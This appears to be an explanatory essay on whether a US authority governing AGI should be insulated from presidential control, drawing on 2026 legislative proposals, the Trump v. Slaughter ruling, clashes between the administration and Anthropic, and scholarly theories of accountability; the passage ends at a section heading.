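# Democratic accountability and an AGI authority insulated from elected control

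## What an insulated AGI authority is and why people propose one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI authority is a public body with power to license, restrict, direct or operate the most capable AI systems. It is insulated if the law protects its members from dismissal or direction by elected politicians. The United States has no such authority, though proposals for one have circulated in Washington since 2023. Supporters want to keep decisions about AGI away from politicians who might use them to reward friends, punish critics or win the next election. The main objections are that voters would lose control of the authority, that it might become a political power in its own right, and that AI companies might capture it, steering it toward their interests and away from the public's.

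People disagree about whether AGI already exists. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Three weeks later Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described AGI as theoretical and kept the word "superintelligence" for systems that would surpass it. President Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". These terms are too loose for a law, so drafters look for something measurable. One bill now before Congress would cover any system whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, according to Stan's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026). Officials can check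 that number against a company's records, but it is a rough guide to what a system can do, and an authority that relied on it would govern many systems that nobody calls AGI.

American federal agencies are of two main kinds. The president may dismiss the head of an executive agency for any reason, or "at will". An independent agency usually has several commissioners with fixed terms and for-cause removal protection, which means they can be removed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices mergers and deceptive business practices, was for decades the standard example. Its statute let a president dismiss a commissioner who took bribes or stopped coming to work, but not one who voted to block a merger the president favored. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that arrangement in Trump v. Slaughter, holding that the heads of agencies exercising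 executive power must be removable at will, while in Trump v. Cook it exempted the Federal Reserve. Every American proposal for an insulated board must now take account of these rulings.

### Three kinds of body

People arguing about "an AGI authority" often conflate institutions that have little in common. The most familiar is a licensing regulator, which decides who may train or sell which AI systems but leaves private companies to build them, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors without running any.

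A board in charge of a state project would own or operate the systems itself. Some American politicians have considered a weaker form of this, in which the government would hold shares in AI companies but not run them. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing that the federal government take equity in the leading AI companies, and Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, used that phrase for the proposal and warned against nationalization. The official bodies that exist, or that Congress has considered, are close to the president. A 2025 bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would create an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon made up of serving officers and under secretaries, all within the chain of command. Chen (2026) reports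 in *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* that Trump named a czar in October 2026 to run what he calls the Super Intelligence Force.

An international authority would get its powers from an agreement between states, and its members would owe their posts to many governments. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposes any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Forkast reports that in the same month all the G20 members endorsed principles advising against any new AI-specific regulators, and that two of Trump's officials had helped to steer those principles.

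The distinction matters because the same safeguard can have opposite effects in different bodies. A fixed term for a licensing commissioner limits what a president can do to the companies, but a fixed term for a board that operates AGI gives control of AGI itself to people whom nobody can dismiss.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The idea of an insulated licensing board entered the congressional debate in September 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would have needed a license from an "independent oversight body", which could audit them and would have required testing before release. Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year (Wilf-Townsend 2026, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*).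 The framework never became law, and the two senators have since sponsored a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, and companies that refused testing would face fines of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). The president can dismiss the Secretary of Energy at will, so the department lacks the independence proposed for the licensing body. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*).

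Most other bills also give the power to a department that the president already controls. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An earlier Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, chose the Department of Commerce. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act does too, and would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing model-testing office, a statutory basis there, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. CAISI is currently part of a standards institute that builds consensus and has no regulatory role, as Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional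 Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. In *AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*, an essay published by his office, Representative Sam Liccardo proposes making CAISI a "referee" that sets safety thresholds, which companies could meet in exchange for relief from state laws. He also wants firewalls against political influence, "particularly under this administration". His proposal would give CAISI some insulation inside a department, without creating a separate board.

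Two proposals in September 2026 revived the idea of a separate agency. On 10 September Representative Ro Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". Developers would have to get their containment measures, including kill switches, certified before releasing a model, and releasing one without certification would be a crime. The two regulators Khanna refers to differ in how insulated they are from elected control. Congress created the nuclear regulator as an independent commission, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration has a single head and belongs to the Department of Transportation. His comparison doesn't specify which of them the AI agency should resemble.

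Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has written widely on the regulatory state, took up that point a day later. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes five members and a chair, arguing that a group deliberates better than a single head and brings in more perspectives. The commission could investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, write rules and impose civil penalties, all subject to the usual judicial review. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license AI systems and whether the companies should pay for it.

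Sunstein sees a good argument in principle for making the commission independent, "to reduce political pressures in this domain", and adds only that there are counterarguments. He also thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress still has the constitutional authority to make it independent. As a fallback, he proposes that the president publicly promise to respect for-cause protection for the members, though he concedes that no court could enforce the promise. The promise would probably make a dismissal more politically damaging, but it would not bind a successor, and it would bind a president least when the president badly wants a different decision, which is when people want insulation.

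The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, would grant much broader powers with much less insulation. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, defined as a system that outperforms people in most domains or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, according to Stan, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Companies would also submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call. Individuals who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

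The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* sets out these powers and lists no removal protection for the department's head. The president can fire the secretaries of existing departments at will, and could do the same here if the new department followed the usual cabinet pattern. The plan's independent element is an advisory board of experts, who would give scientific and technical advice but make no decisions. The bill's sponsors may not welcome the control this design gives a president over the pause, which would end only when the department had its staff and its rules. A president could prolong the pause by filling the posts slowly, or shorten it by quickly filling them with friends of the industry. This is hypothetical for now, since the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, as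 Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Some critics oppose licensing regardless of who controls the licensing body. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a regulator in August 2026, David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licenses and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This dispute is about how much the state should regulate, which is a separate question from whether the regulator should be insulated. One can favor strict licensing under close presidential control, or light rules under a board that the president cannot control.

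### Two episodes of 2026

Much of the recent interest in insulation comes from two Trump administration actions against Anthropic. The first began in late February as a contract dispute. The Department of Defense wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign entities. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Trump told civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, according to *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026).

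The department had a serious democratic argument that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. The problem was the remedy. The department could have bought from another vendor, but Hegseth tried to cut this one off from a large part of the economy. Wilf-Townsend writes that many observers thought the moves unlawful from the start, and a federal court ordered the government not to carry them out. Senator Elissa Slotkin tried to settle the underlying question through legislation. Her AI Guardrails Act would bar the department from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorization, and from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or to launch nuclear weapons.

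The second episode came in June, when Anthropic launched its newest models after a two-month limited release during which it briefed the government. Three days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control powers to require government approval before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic said the directive in effect forced it to disable both models for every customer, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

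The government cited national security, specifically the worry that the models could help people carry out cyberattacks. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees the order as part of a wider shift. The White House had just set up a voluntary program under the National Security Agency to test models' cyber capabilities, and officials were considering mandatory licensing before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. The general concern gained some support in July, when OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. Anthropic disputed that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous. It objected that rival models could do the same and that officials had shown almost none of their evidence, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion article whose main complaint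 is that the country has no neutral way to settle such a dispute. A large group of cybersecurity experts also opposed the order within days.

The order kept models of this class off the market only briefly. By November, Anthropic had publicly released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, grants that the government had reason to worry about cyberattacks. He objects that officials acted alone, without published standards, without showing their reasons, and apparently against one company when its competitors might be in a similar position. Anthropic was not the only target, however. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, though this was a request and Anthropic received a binding order. Wilf-Townsend worries more that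 if a handful of "national champion" companies come to dominate AI, a president who can punish one of them can as easily protect another, and the companies will have good reason to bargain for favors. People who want stricter regulation can share this reason for insulating an AGI authority.

The two episodes are weaker evidence for an insulated AGI authority than they first appear, though. Hegseth acted as a customer with power over military contracts, and a separate AI board would have had no say in that; a court stopped him. Lutnick used export controls, which would have stayed with Commerce unless Congress had moved them or given the new board the last word. Even Wilf-Townsend thinks the executive is unlikely to give up national security reviews and would be unwise to do so. A board could have helped more modestly by publishing standards in advance and testing the models itself, giving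 Congress and the public something to weigh against the government's undisclosed evidence. Wilf-Townsend would now give that work to independent private auditors, because Slaughter has ruled out the independent agency. In July, Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits of this kind.

The episodes do show why insulation appeals to people who have just watched a cabinet secretary take a product off the market on a Friday evening. Another argument for it, which does not depend on the events of 2026, is that elected politicians cannot be trusted to keep to a cautious policy under pressure from an election or a rival country. Under either argument, the public would have to accept officials who can refuse a president. Those officials could also forbid a system that most voters want, or approve one that most voters fear, and then serve out their terms, which raises the question of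 whom they would answer to.

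## Answering for decisions and being controlled

Officials who can refuse a president's orders may still have to explain their decisions to Congress, the courts and the press. Scholars define accountability in different ways, so an insulated AGI authority that had to explain itself like this would be accountable under some definitions but not others.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, court or auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes waste usually has no power to stop it, but parliament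 can then press the minister. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, since otherwise the actor is just volunteering information.

Accountability in Bovens's sense excludes several things that agencies call accountability. If an AGI board put all its test results online, it would be transparent, but no particular forum would have to study them and reach a judgment. If it consulted the public before each decision, it would be taking advice, whereas accountability concerns what an official has already done.

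Goetz and Jenkins (2004), in *Accountability*, use a simpler division that the political scientist Andreas Schedler drew in 1999. Answerability means that power-holders have to explain their actions, and enforcement means that someone can punish them for poor or criminal performance. Different groups often provide the two. As Papadopoulos (2023) describes in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, voters can remove a government but know little about what it did, while journalists may know a great deal but have no formal power to punish anyone.

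*Pathologies of Accountability* (Koppell, 2005) separates five meanings of accountability: transparency (the organization reveals what it did), liability (it faces consequences), controllability (it does what its principal wants), responsibility (it follows the rules) and responsiveness (it meets people's needs or demands). A principal is the person or body that an official acts for and that may direct or sanction the official. Koppell studied ICANN, which administers the internet's address directory, and argues that conflicting expectations of accountability made it harder to run. An AGI board could easily have the same trouble. If a president wants the board to follow orders and a court wants it to follow its statute, each may call it unaccountable when it obeys the other.

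Most of the dispute over an insulated authority is about answerability and controllability. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify decisions to someone entitled to question them. Controllability is a principal's power to direct, overrule, replace or abolish the decision-maker. The chair of the Federal Reserve is answerable but not controllable day to day. The chair testifies to Congress twice a year, often under hostile questioning, but neither the committee nor the president can change interest rates. A White House aide is more controllable than answerable. The president can fire the aide at any time, but the aide rarely testifies and may never explain a decision in public.

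By Bovens's definition, the Fed chair is accountable to Congress, while the aide is accountable only to the president, and in private. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls one person accountable to another if the first has a duty to act on the other's behalf and the other can punish or reward the performance. This definition doesn't require explanation, so the aide easily qualifies. Arthur Lupia, whom Bovens quotes, treats an agent as accountable if the principal "can exercise control over the agent". An insulated board is almost automatically unaccountable to the president under Lupia's definition, but under Bovens's its accountability depends on who questions it and what can happen to it afterwards.

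Defenders of independent agencies tend to start from Bovens's view of accountability as answering for decisions. Majone (1998), an influential theorist of regulation, argues that agencies can be independent of direct political control and still be publicly accountable, because American agencies have to give reasons, hold hearings and face legislators and judges. Majone also concedes that elected principals can delegate their powers but not their legitimacy. Juan Linz, a scholar of democratization, however, warned against relying too much on courts and independent agencies, since they are not accountable to the public themselves. He was speaking at a Vienna conference that Waldrauch (1998) summarized in *Institutionalizing Horizontal Accountability*. Linz thought that, apart from free elections, what mattered was whether a legislature could hold the government to account.

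Part of this disagreement is about what kind of official the board's members are. Grant and Keohane, two scholars of world politics, distinguish an agent, who acts faithfully for a principal, from a trustee, who faithfully performs the duties of an office. Supporters of insulation want the members to be trustees. A trustee can ignore the president without failing in their duties, but someone must still be able to tell whether a trustee is faithful, lazy or corrupt.

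### Punishing bad officials and choosing good ones

The threat of removal can give officials a reason to work, and removing them can make room for someone better. Fearon calls the first sanctioning and the second selecting, and thinks elections are often more useful for selecting because voters see so little of what politicians do.

*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models the long-run effects of the power to replace officials. Some officials in the model always work hard, while opportunists dislike effort and work only to keep the job. The public sees an imperfect sign of how hard the incumbent has worked, then keeps or replaces that person. If officials mind effort only a little, care about the future, and results show clearly how hard they worked, the fear of replacement can make even opportunists work all the time. Under the same conditions, however, the public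 may instead dismiss people with better-than-average reputations because it expects newcomers to try harder, and shirking opportunists keep returning to office. If incentives are too weak to keep opportunists working, the outcome is, surprisingly, more certain, because every opportunist eventually loses office and the public eventually finds an official who always works hard and keeps that person permanently.

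Kartik and colleagues apply the bad pattern to civil servants and warn that replacing them can become a self-fulfilling norm that destroys their reason to perform. That supports some insulation, but the rest of the model is less encouraging for an AGI board. If a board works from secret evidence, the public can't judge its effort well, so the threat of replacement would discipline it only weakly and accountability would depend mostly on selecting good members. Selection can take many rounds, and fixed terms make each round longer. The model also doesn't include the possibility that a single mistake ends the game.

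### Channels of control other than removal

For-cause protection blocks only one of the ways politicians steer an agency. The Regulatory Review's *The False Dichotomy of Agency Independence* (2014) objects to sorting agencies into "independent" and "executive" by that feature alone, because agencies also differ in other parts of their design.

Appointment is a slow but strong form of control. On a board of five with staggered five-year terms, one seat opens each year, so a new president can name a majority by the third year, or sooner if members resign. The Senate has to confirm the nominees, so it shares in the choice.

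Congress can also cut the board's budget, but this gives it only crude control. With less money, the board would have fewer inspectors, but it could still order a company to halt a model, since the order would cost the board almost nothing and the company a great deal. A cut might even keep models off the market for longer if the law required a license and the board lacked the staff to grant it. Congress would lose much of this influence if companies funded the board through fees, an option that Sunstein leaves open for his proposed commission.

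Congress's most complete form of control is to rewrite the statute. As *Political Controls*, a chapter on administrative law, points out, Congress can narrow an agency's discretion at any time and to any extent by amending the law that created the agency. It can also abolish the agency. Both steps need a majority in each house and normally the president's signature. A hearing needs only a committee, which can make the board's members explain a vote and embarrass them for it, but cannot order them to change it.

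Procedural duties constrain an agency before anyone has complained. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators use rules about hearings, evidence and the burden of proof to tilt an agency's later decisions toward the interests they meant to serve, even after those legislators have left office. For an AGI board, the burden of proof would determine what happens when a model's safety is uncertain. The model would stay off the market if the company had to show it was safe, but could be released if the board had to show it was dangerous. Congress could assign the burden in one sentence of a statute, and would probably decide more cases that way than a president could by firing people.

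Scholars who stress these channels argue that an agency can be under control even though nobody in particular controls it. Majone explains this in terms of design, contrasting older theories, which looked for control at one fixed point, with later work, which treats it as the joint effect of many instruments. The opposing view goes back at least to Herman Finer's wartime dispute with Carl Friedrich. As *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts, Finer held that democratic government rests on clear lines of command.

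Terry Moe, a political scientist, attacked the stronger claim that Congress dominates the agencies. According to adambrown.info's *Moe*, a summary of that critique, the theorists assumed control and then illustrated how it might work, which shows only that control is possible. Legislators look into an agency when doing so can win them votes, and they usually have more important concerns. Evidence from Europe fits this. Thatcher, in *The third force?*, studied regulators in four countries between 1990 and 2001 and found that politicians had kept many formal controls but largely left them unused. The politicians may have lost interest, or the regulators may have avoided provoking them, in which case the controls worked without being used. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, and Clinton et al. (2014) resorted to asking nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus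 to compare the influence of Congress and the president.

A small example shows how much of the paradoxical claim is right. Suppose the strictness of AI licensing is measured from 0 to 10, and the president wants 3, the House 4 and the Senate 7. If the board chooses 9, all three would prefer 7, so they can agree on a law to overrule it. If the board chooses 5, the president and the House want less and the Senate wants more, so no change can pass. The same is true anywhere between 3 and 7. The board is under control in that it cannot go to extremes, but its members decide within that range. The range widens as the president, House and Senate move further apart, and widens further if Congress is too busy to act.

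When a president loses power over the board, the board itself may gain it. Judges and litigants often assume that one branch's loss is another's gain, which *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* calls the zero-sum argument. Protecting the board from dismissal would take power from the president, but Congress would gain little of it unless the two houses could agree on what to do.

### A halted release

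Suppose Congress has created a five-member licensing board with staggered five-year terms, and the members' protection from removal without cause has somehow survived *Slaughter*. A company applies to release a new model. An intelligence agency sends the board a classified report concluding that the model can help attackers break into the computers that run power stations. The board votes three to two to halt the release and publishes a one-paragraph explanation. The times below are rough estimates.

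| | Can demand reasons? | Can reverse the halt? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Yes, including the classified report, because the intelligence agencies work for the president | No, but can fill seats as terms end | Up to three years for a new majority |
| Congress | Yes, though only some members and staff would see the secret evidence | Yes, by passing a law | Days if nearly everyone agrees, otherwise months or never |
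| Courts | Yes, once the company sues; judges can read secret evidence in private | Yes, if the halt was unlawful or the board's reasoning was inadequate | Days or weeks for a temporary order, months or longer for a judgment |
| Public | Only what the board publishes | No, but can vote out politicians who could | Up to two years until the next congressional election |
| The company | The unclassified part of the case | Not directly, but can sue, or fix the model and apply again | Weeks or months, depending on the repair |

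The company has the most at stake but sees very little of the evidence, which was Anthropic's complaint about the export-control order in June 2026. Its competitors may see even less, although they need to know what went wrong to avoid building the same thing. The members of Congress who read the report can't tell their voters what was in it, so the public would have to judge the board through representatives who can't explain their own verdict. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the board relied on intelligence analysts, who may have relied on someone else's tests. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Publishing each board member's vote would help a little.

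The president's position is stronger than the table suggests. The board is not very insulated, because it depends on the president's intelligence agencies for its evidence, and the president could tell them to send less in future. Presidents also control what the government classifies, so this one could publish the report if it looked weak.

Without the for-cause protection, which Slaughter removes, the president could fire the three members who voted for the halt that same afternoon. But the order would stay in force until enough members were in office to vote again, and the Senate would have to confirm the replacements unless the statute allowed temporary ones. A threat of dismissal would work much faster, since a worried member could change their vote overnight, and the public might never learn why.

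Congress could make the board more accountable without giving anyone the power to overrule it. It could make every secret halt expire after, say, 60 days unless the board defended it before a committee cleared to see the evidence. It could also let a lawyer with a security clearance argue the company's side.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

A wrongful halt does damage, but someone can lift it. Suppose instead that the board lets the company publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. People around the world could copy them within hours. A hearing might expose the mistake, end several careers and lead to a better law, but neither the hearing nor a later vote would get the weights back.

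Bovens points out that officials adjust their decisions to the criticism they anticipate, so the prospect of a hearing should make board members more careful. But losing a seat is a small penalty compared with a catastrophe, and it would hardly deter a member about to retire. Answerability is therefore not enough for approvals that could lead to catastrophe, and someone outside the board needs a chance to stop them before they take effect.

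A body can hold officials to account before they act without fully controlling them. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the consequences an official may face. Some parliamentary committees make ministers explain their position before a European meeting, and change it if the explanation is unconvincing. At the Vienna conference Philippe Schmitter, another political scientist, argued that accountability should cover decisions officials are about to make. An AGI board could be required to defend any irreversible approval in advance, before a body able to block it. Politicians could then stop a release the board favored but could not force one it had halted.

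In the United States, a congressional committee could not hold such a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha (1983) that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law. Congress could instead impose a waiting period on decisions and pass a law during that time. The president could probably hold the veto, but that would give another way to act against companies to an administration that has already used export controls against one of them.

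Any political veto also brings back some of the pressure that insulation was meant to keep out. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, show that reelection lets the public screen and discipline officials but may also lead them to pander to public opinion and neglect minorities. Even with a one-way veto, politicians could block a useful model because voters feared it.

Blocking a model can also cause irreversible harm. If the model would have sped up the search for a cancer drug, patients may die during the delay, and a country that waits may never catch up with a rival that didn't. People who give those losses as much weight as a catastrophic release will see no reason for the veto to work in only one direction. The argument for a one-way veto depends on the judgment that officials can usually notice and end a costly delay, while a bad enough release might leave nobody able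 to correct anything.

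## The argument that only presidential removal makes an agency democratic

Unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone exercising it. The theory now governs American law, and Chief Justice John Roberts based the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) on it. Under this theory, an AGI board is undemocratic if the president cannot remove its members, even if it is subject to hearings, budget cuts and waiting periods.

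Roberts begins with Article II of the Constitution, which places "the executive Power" in "a President". One person can't enforce every federal law, so Congress creates offices to help. Roberts argues that the people who fill them have no power of their own and only exercise the president's. On this view, an official who can defy the president and keep the job is using the president's power against the president, so the president must be able to dismiss officials for any reason. Roberts concludes that because voters elect one person who answers for the whole executive branch, they know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when it governs badly.

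That last step is the democratic part of the argument, and Roberts takes much of it from Alexander Hamilton. Most states in 1787 had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent, and Hamilton thought shared power let everyone involved blame everyone else. An AGI board that halted a model by three votes to two would have the same problem. A voter who had wanted the model would struggle to find anyone to punish, because the two dissenters would disown the decision, the other three could point to an intelligence report, and the president could say the law forbade interference.

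### From 1789 to 2026

The Constitution provides for impeachment but has no other rule about dismissing officials. The First Congress faced this gap in 1789, when it created the Department of Foreign Affairs. After days of debate, it chose wording that assumed the president could dismiss the secretary without the Senate's consent. James Madison defended this "Decision of 1789" as preserving a chain in which the lowest officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community.

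In Myers v. United States (1926) the Court relied on that decision to uphold Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, although a statute required the Senate's consent. But nine years later, in Humphrey's Executor, it ruled against Franklin Roosevelt's firing of a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The justices unanimously upheld the commissioners' for-cause protection on the ground that their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Morrison v. Olson (1988) extended such protection to a prosecutor who investigated senior officials.

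Then the Court began to retreat. In Free Enterprise Fund (2010), it struck down a design that put two layers of for-cause protection between the president and an accounting regulator. In Seila Law (2020), it struck down the removal protection for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director. Roberts suggested in that case that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a multimember commission, but six years later he ruled out that option too.

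The 2026 case began when Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats, in March 2025. He said they were out of step with his administration's priorities but did not accuse them of neglecting their duties. The Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled what remained of Humphrey's Executor. Roberts reasoned that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and that all of this is executive power. A board that licensed AI models and fined developers would do much the same things.

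The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. But the Supreme Court majority did not define the outer limits of executive power or decide how far Congress may protect officials below the top of an agency. It also treated the Federal Reserve as distinct because of the Fed's history.

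### The dissenters' replies

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, first disputes the history. In her reading, Congress debated in 1789 whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal, but never decided whether it could limit the reasons for one. Hamilton, the majority's main authority for a single strong executive, had written that the Senate's consent would be necessary to remove officers. Jonathan Gienapp and Andrea Katz, two legal scholars quoted by the Brennan Center, find "a cacophony of disagreement" on the subject from the nation's earliest days. Roberts replies that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict pardons.

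The history matters for what American law allows, but it can't settle whether an insulated board is undemocratic. *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that the European Union requires its privacy regulators to be independent of the government of the day. Few people would conclude that this makes its member states undemocratic.

Sotomayor also denies that commissioners simply borrow the president's power. She points out that Congress creates their offices and writes the laws they carry out, and that the Senate confirms the commissioners. Roberts answers that this reasoning has no limit, since it would let Congress put the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department outside the president's control. Sotomayor notes that Congress never did this to the EPA in some ninety years under Humphrey's Executor.

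Her reply to the claim that *only* removal keeps officials answerable is stronger, because it can be checked against the record. Presidents usually choose which commissioner chairs an agency, and they can influence the agency through its budget. The FTC's priorities changed visibly under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. MacCarthy similarly notes that the communications regulator's chair under Obama imposed net neutrality rules on internet providers, and that its chair under Trump promptly repealed them. He regards such swings as part of democracy and expects the ruling to change little.

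MacCarthy may be underrating how much control the removal power adds. A chair sets an agency's general direction, but a threat to fire the member with the deciding vote can settle a particular case. He once proposed for-cause protection for a new digital regulator to shield specific decisions. An AGI authority might make only a handful of decisions that matter greatly, so protecting them from such threats could be the main reason to insulate it.

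Roberts also argues that insulation doesn't remove politics. A commission free of the president, he writes, often just becomes more subservient to Congress, and he cites a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the dissenters. The argument has some force, because commissioners who can't count on a president's protection have more reason to fear a hostile committee. But Congress has not found the FTC easy to command. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Legislative Vetoes for Independent Agencies* (2025) recounts that in 1980 Congress tried to take back some of the commission's power by giving itself a veto, which it probably would not have needed if it already controlled the commission. Three years later, the Chadha ruling made such vetoes unconstitutional.

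Sotomayor thinks even a perfectly obedient agency might be a bad one, because the Constitution also values stability and impartiality. She thinks elected politicians should decide how much of each to trade for responsiveness. They did so repeatedly, starting in 1887, when Congress created the first modern independent commission to regulate the railroads, and more than a dozen presidents went along with the practice. On this view, the Court invoked democracy to override a choice that elected politicians had made. Roberts responds that popularity can't cure a constitutional defect, and recalls that Congress had enacted nearly 300 legislative vetoes before the Court struck down the device in Chadha.

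A better democratic response is that a law binds people who never voted for the legislators who passed it. If Congress created an insulated AGI board in 2027, the voters of 2035 would have to live with it unless they could get the law repealed. Earlier elections can authorize insulation, but their authority weakens with time, and it may weaken fast on a subject that changes as quickly as AI.

### Who inherits the experts' powers

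Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but wrote separately, partly to attack the ideal behind independent agencies. He traced that ideal to Woodrow Wilson, who was a scholar of administration before entering politics and admired the Prussian bureaucracy. Wilson wanted trained experts to run modern government at a distance from voters, and he compared public interference to letting "a rustic" handle "delicate machinery."

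Gorsuch thinks this plan failed early, and his example is William Humphrey, the commissioner whom Roosevelt fired. Humphrey was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race. He owed his post more to party loyalty than to expertise, and he had close ties to lumber interests that the FTC had recently investigated. Gorsuch suggests several reasons for the failure, including that politicians still made the appointments and that even technical experts have to weigh competing values.

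The second reason applies directly to AGI, since no test can determine how much risk of catastrophe a board should accept in return for faster medical research. The first reason is less helpful to Gorsuch's side. Presidents who can fire members will still choose them, and fear of dismissal wouldn't make a member like Humphrey more expert.

Gorsuch then describes the consequences of the ruling he joined. Over ninety years Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed presidents would not control them. The president now in effect holds those powers. A company that has angered the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, Gorsuch writes, but not a coordinated series of rules, hearings and prosecutions by several. Anthropic faced a small version of this in 2026 from the Defense and Commerce departments, both of which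 the president already controlled.

*The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) reports that within days of the ruling, the FTC asserted that its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices could override some state AI laws, which shows how far an old statute can be stretched. The ruling may not have caused this, because Trump's dismissals had left only Republicans on the commission long before. But a future president can now have the FTC extend this position, or reverse it by replacing the commissioners.

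Congress would find it hard to take such powers back. A simple majority in each house can delegate authority if the president signs the bill, but a president who wants to keep that authority can veto a bill to reclaim it, and Congress then needs two thirds of each house to override. Gorsuch would have the courts enforce stricter limits on what Congress may delegate. Just Security's *Justice Gorsuch’s Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress* objects to that remedy. If Gorsuch's view prevailed, courts might strike down a statute that merely told an AGI authority to license "safe" systems, and Congress might have to decide how safe a system must be.

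Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, is more optimistic about presidential control. In *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*, published in The Regulatory Review, she welcomes presidents' new ability to make independent agencies compare the costs and benefits of major rules, as other agencies have long had to do. She thinks the independent agencies' analysis has been weaker without this requirement, though she also expects larger policy swings between administrations. An AGI authority might benefit from having to defend its estimates to skeptical economists. But cost-benefit analysis works less well for a disaster that has never happened, because the result depends almost entirely on the probability someone assigns to it.

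### One vote for everything

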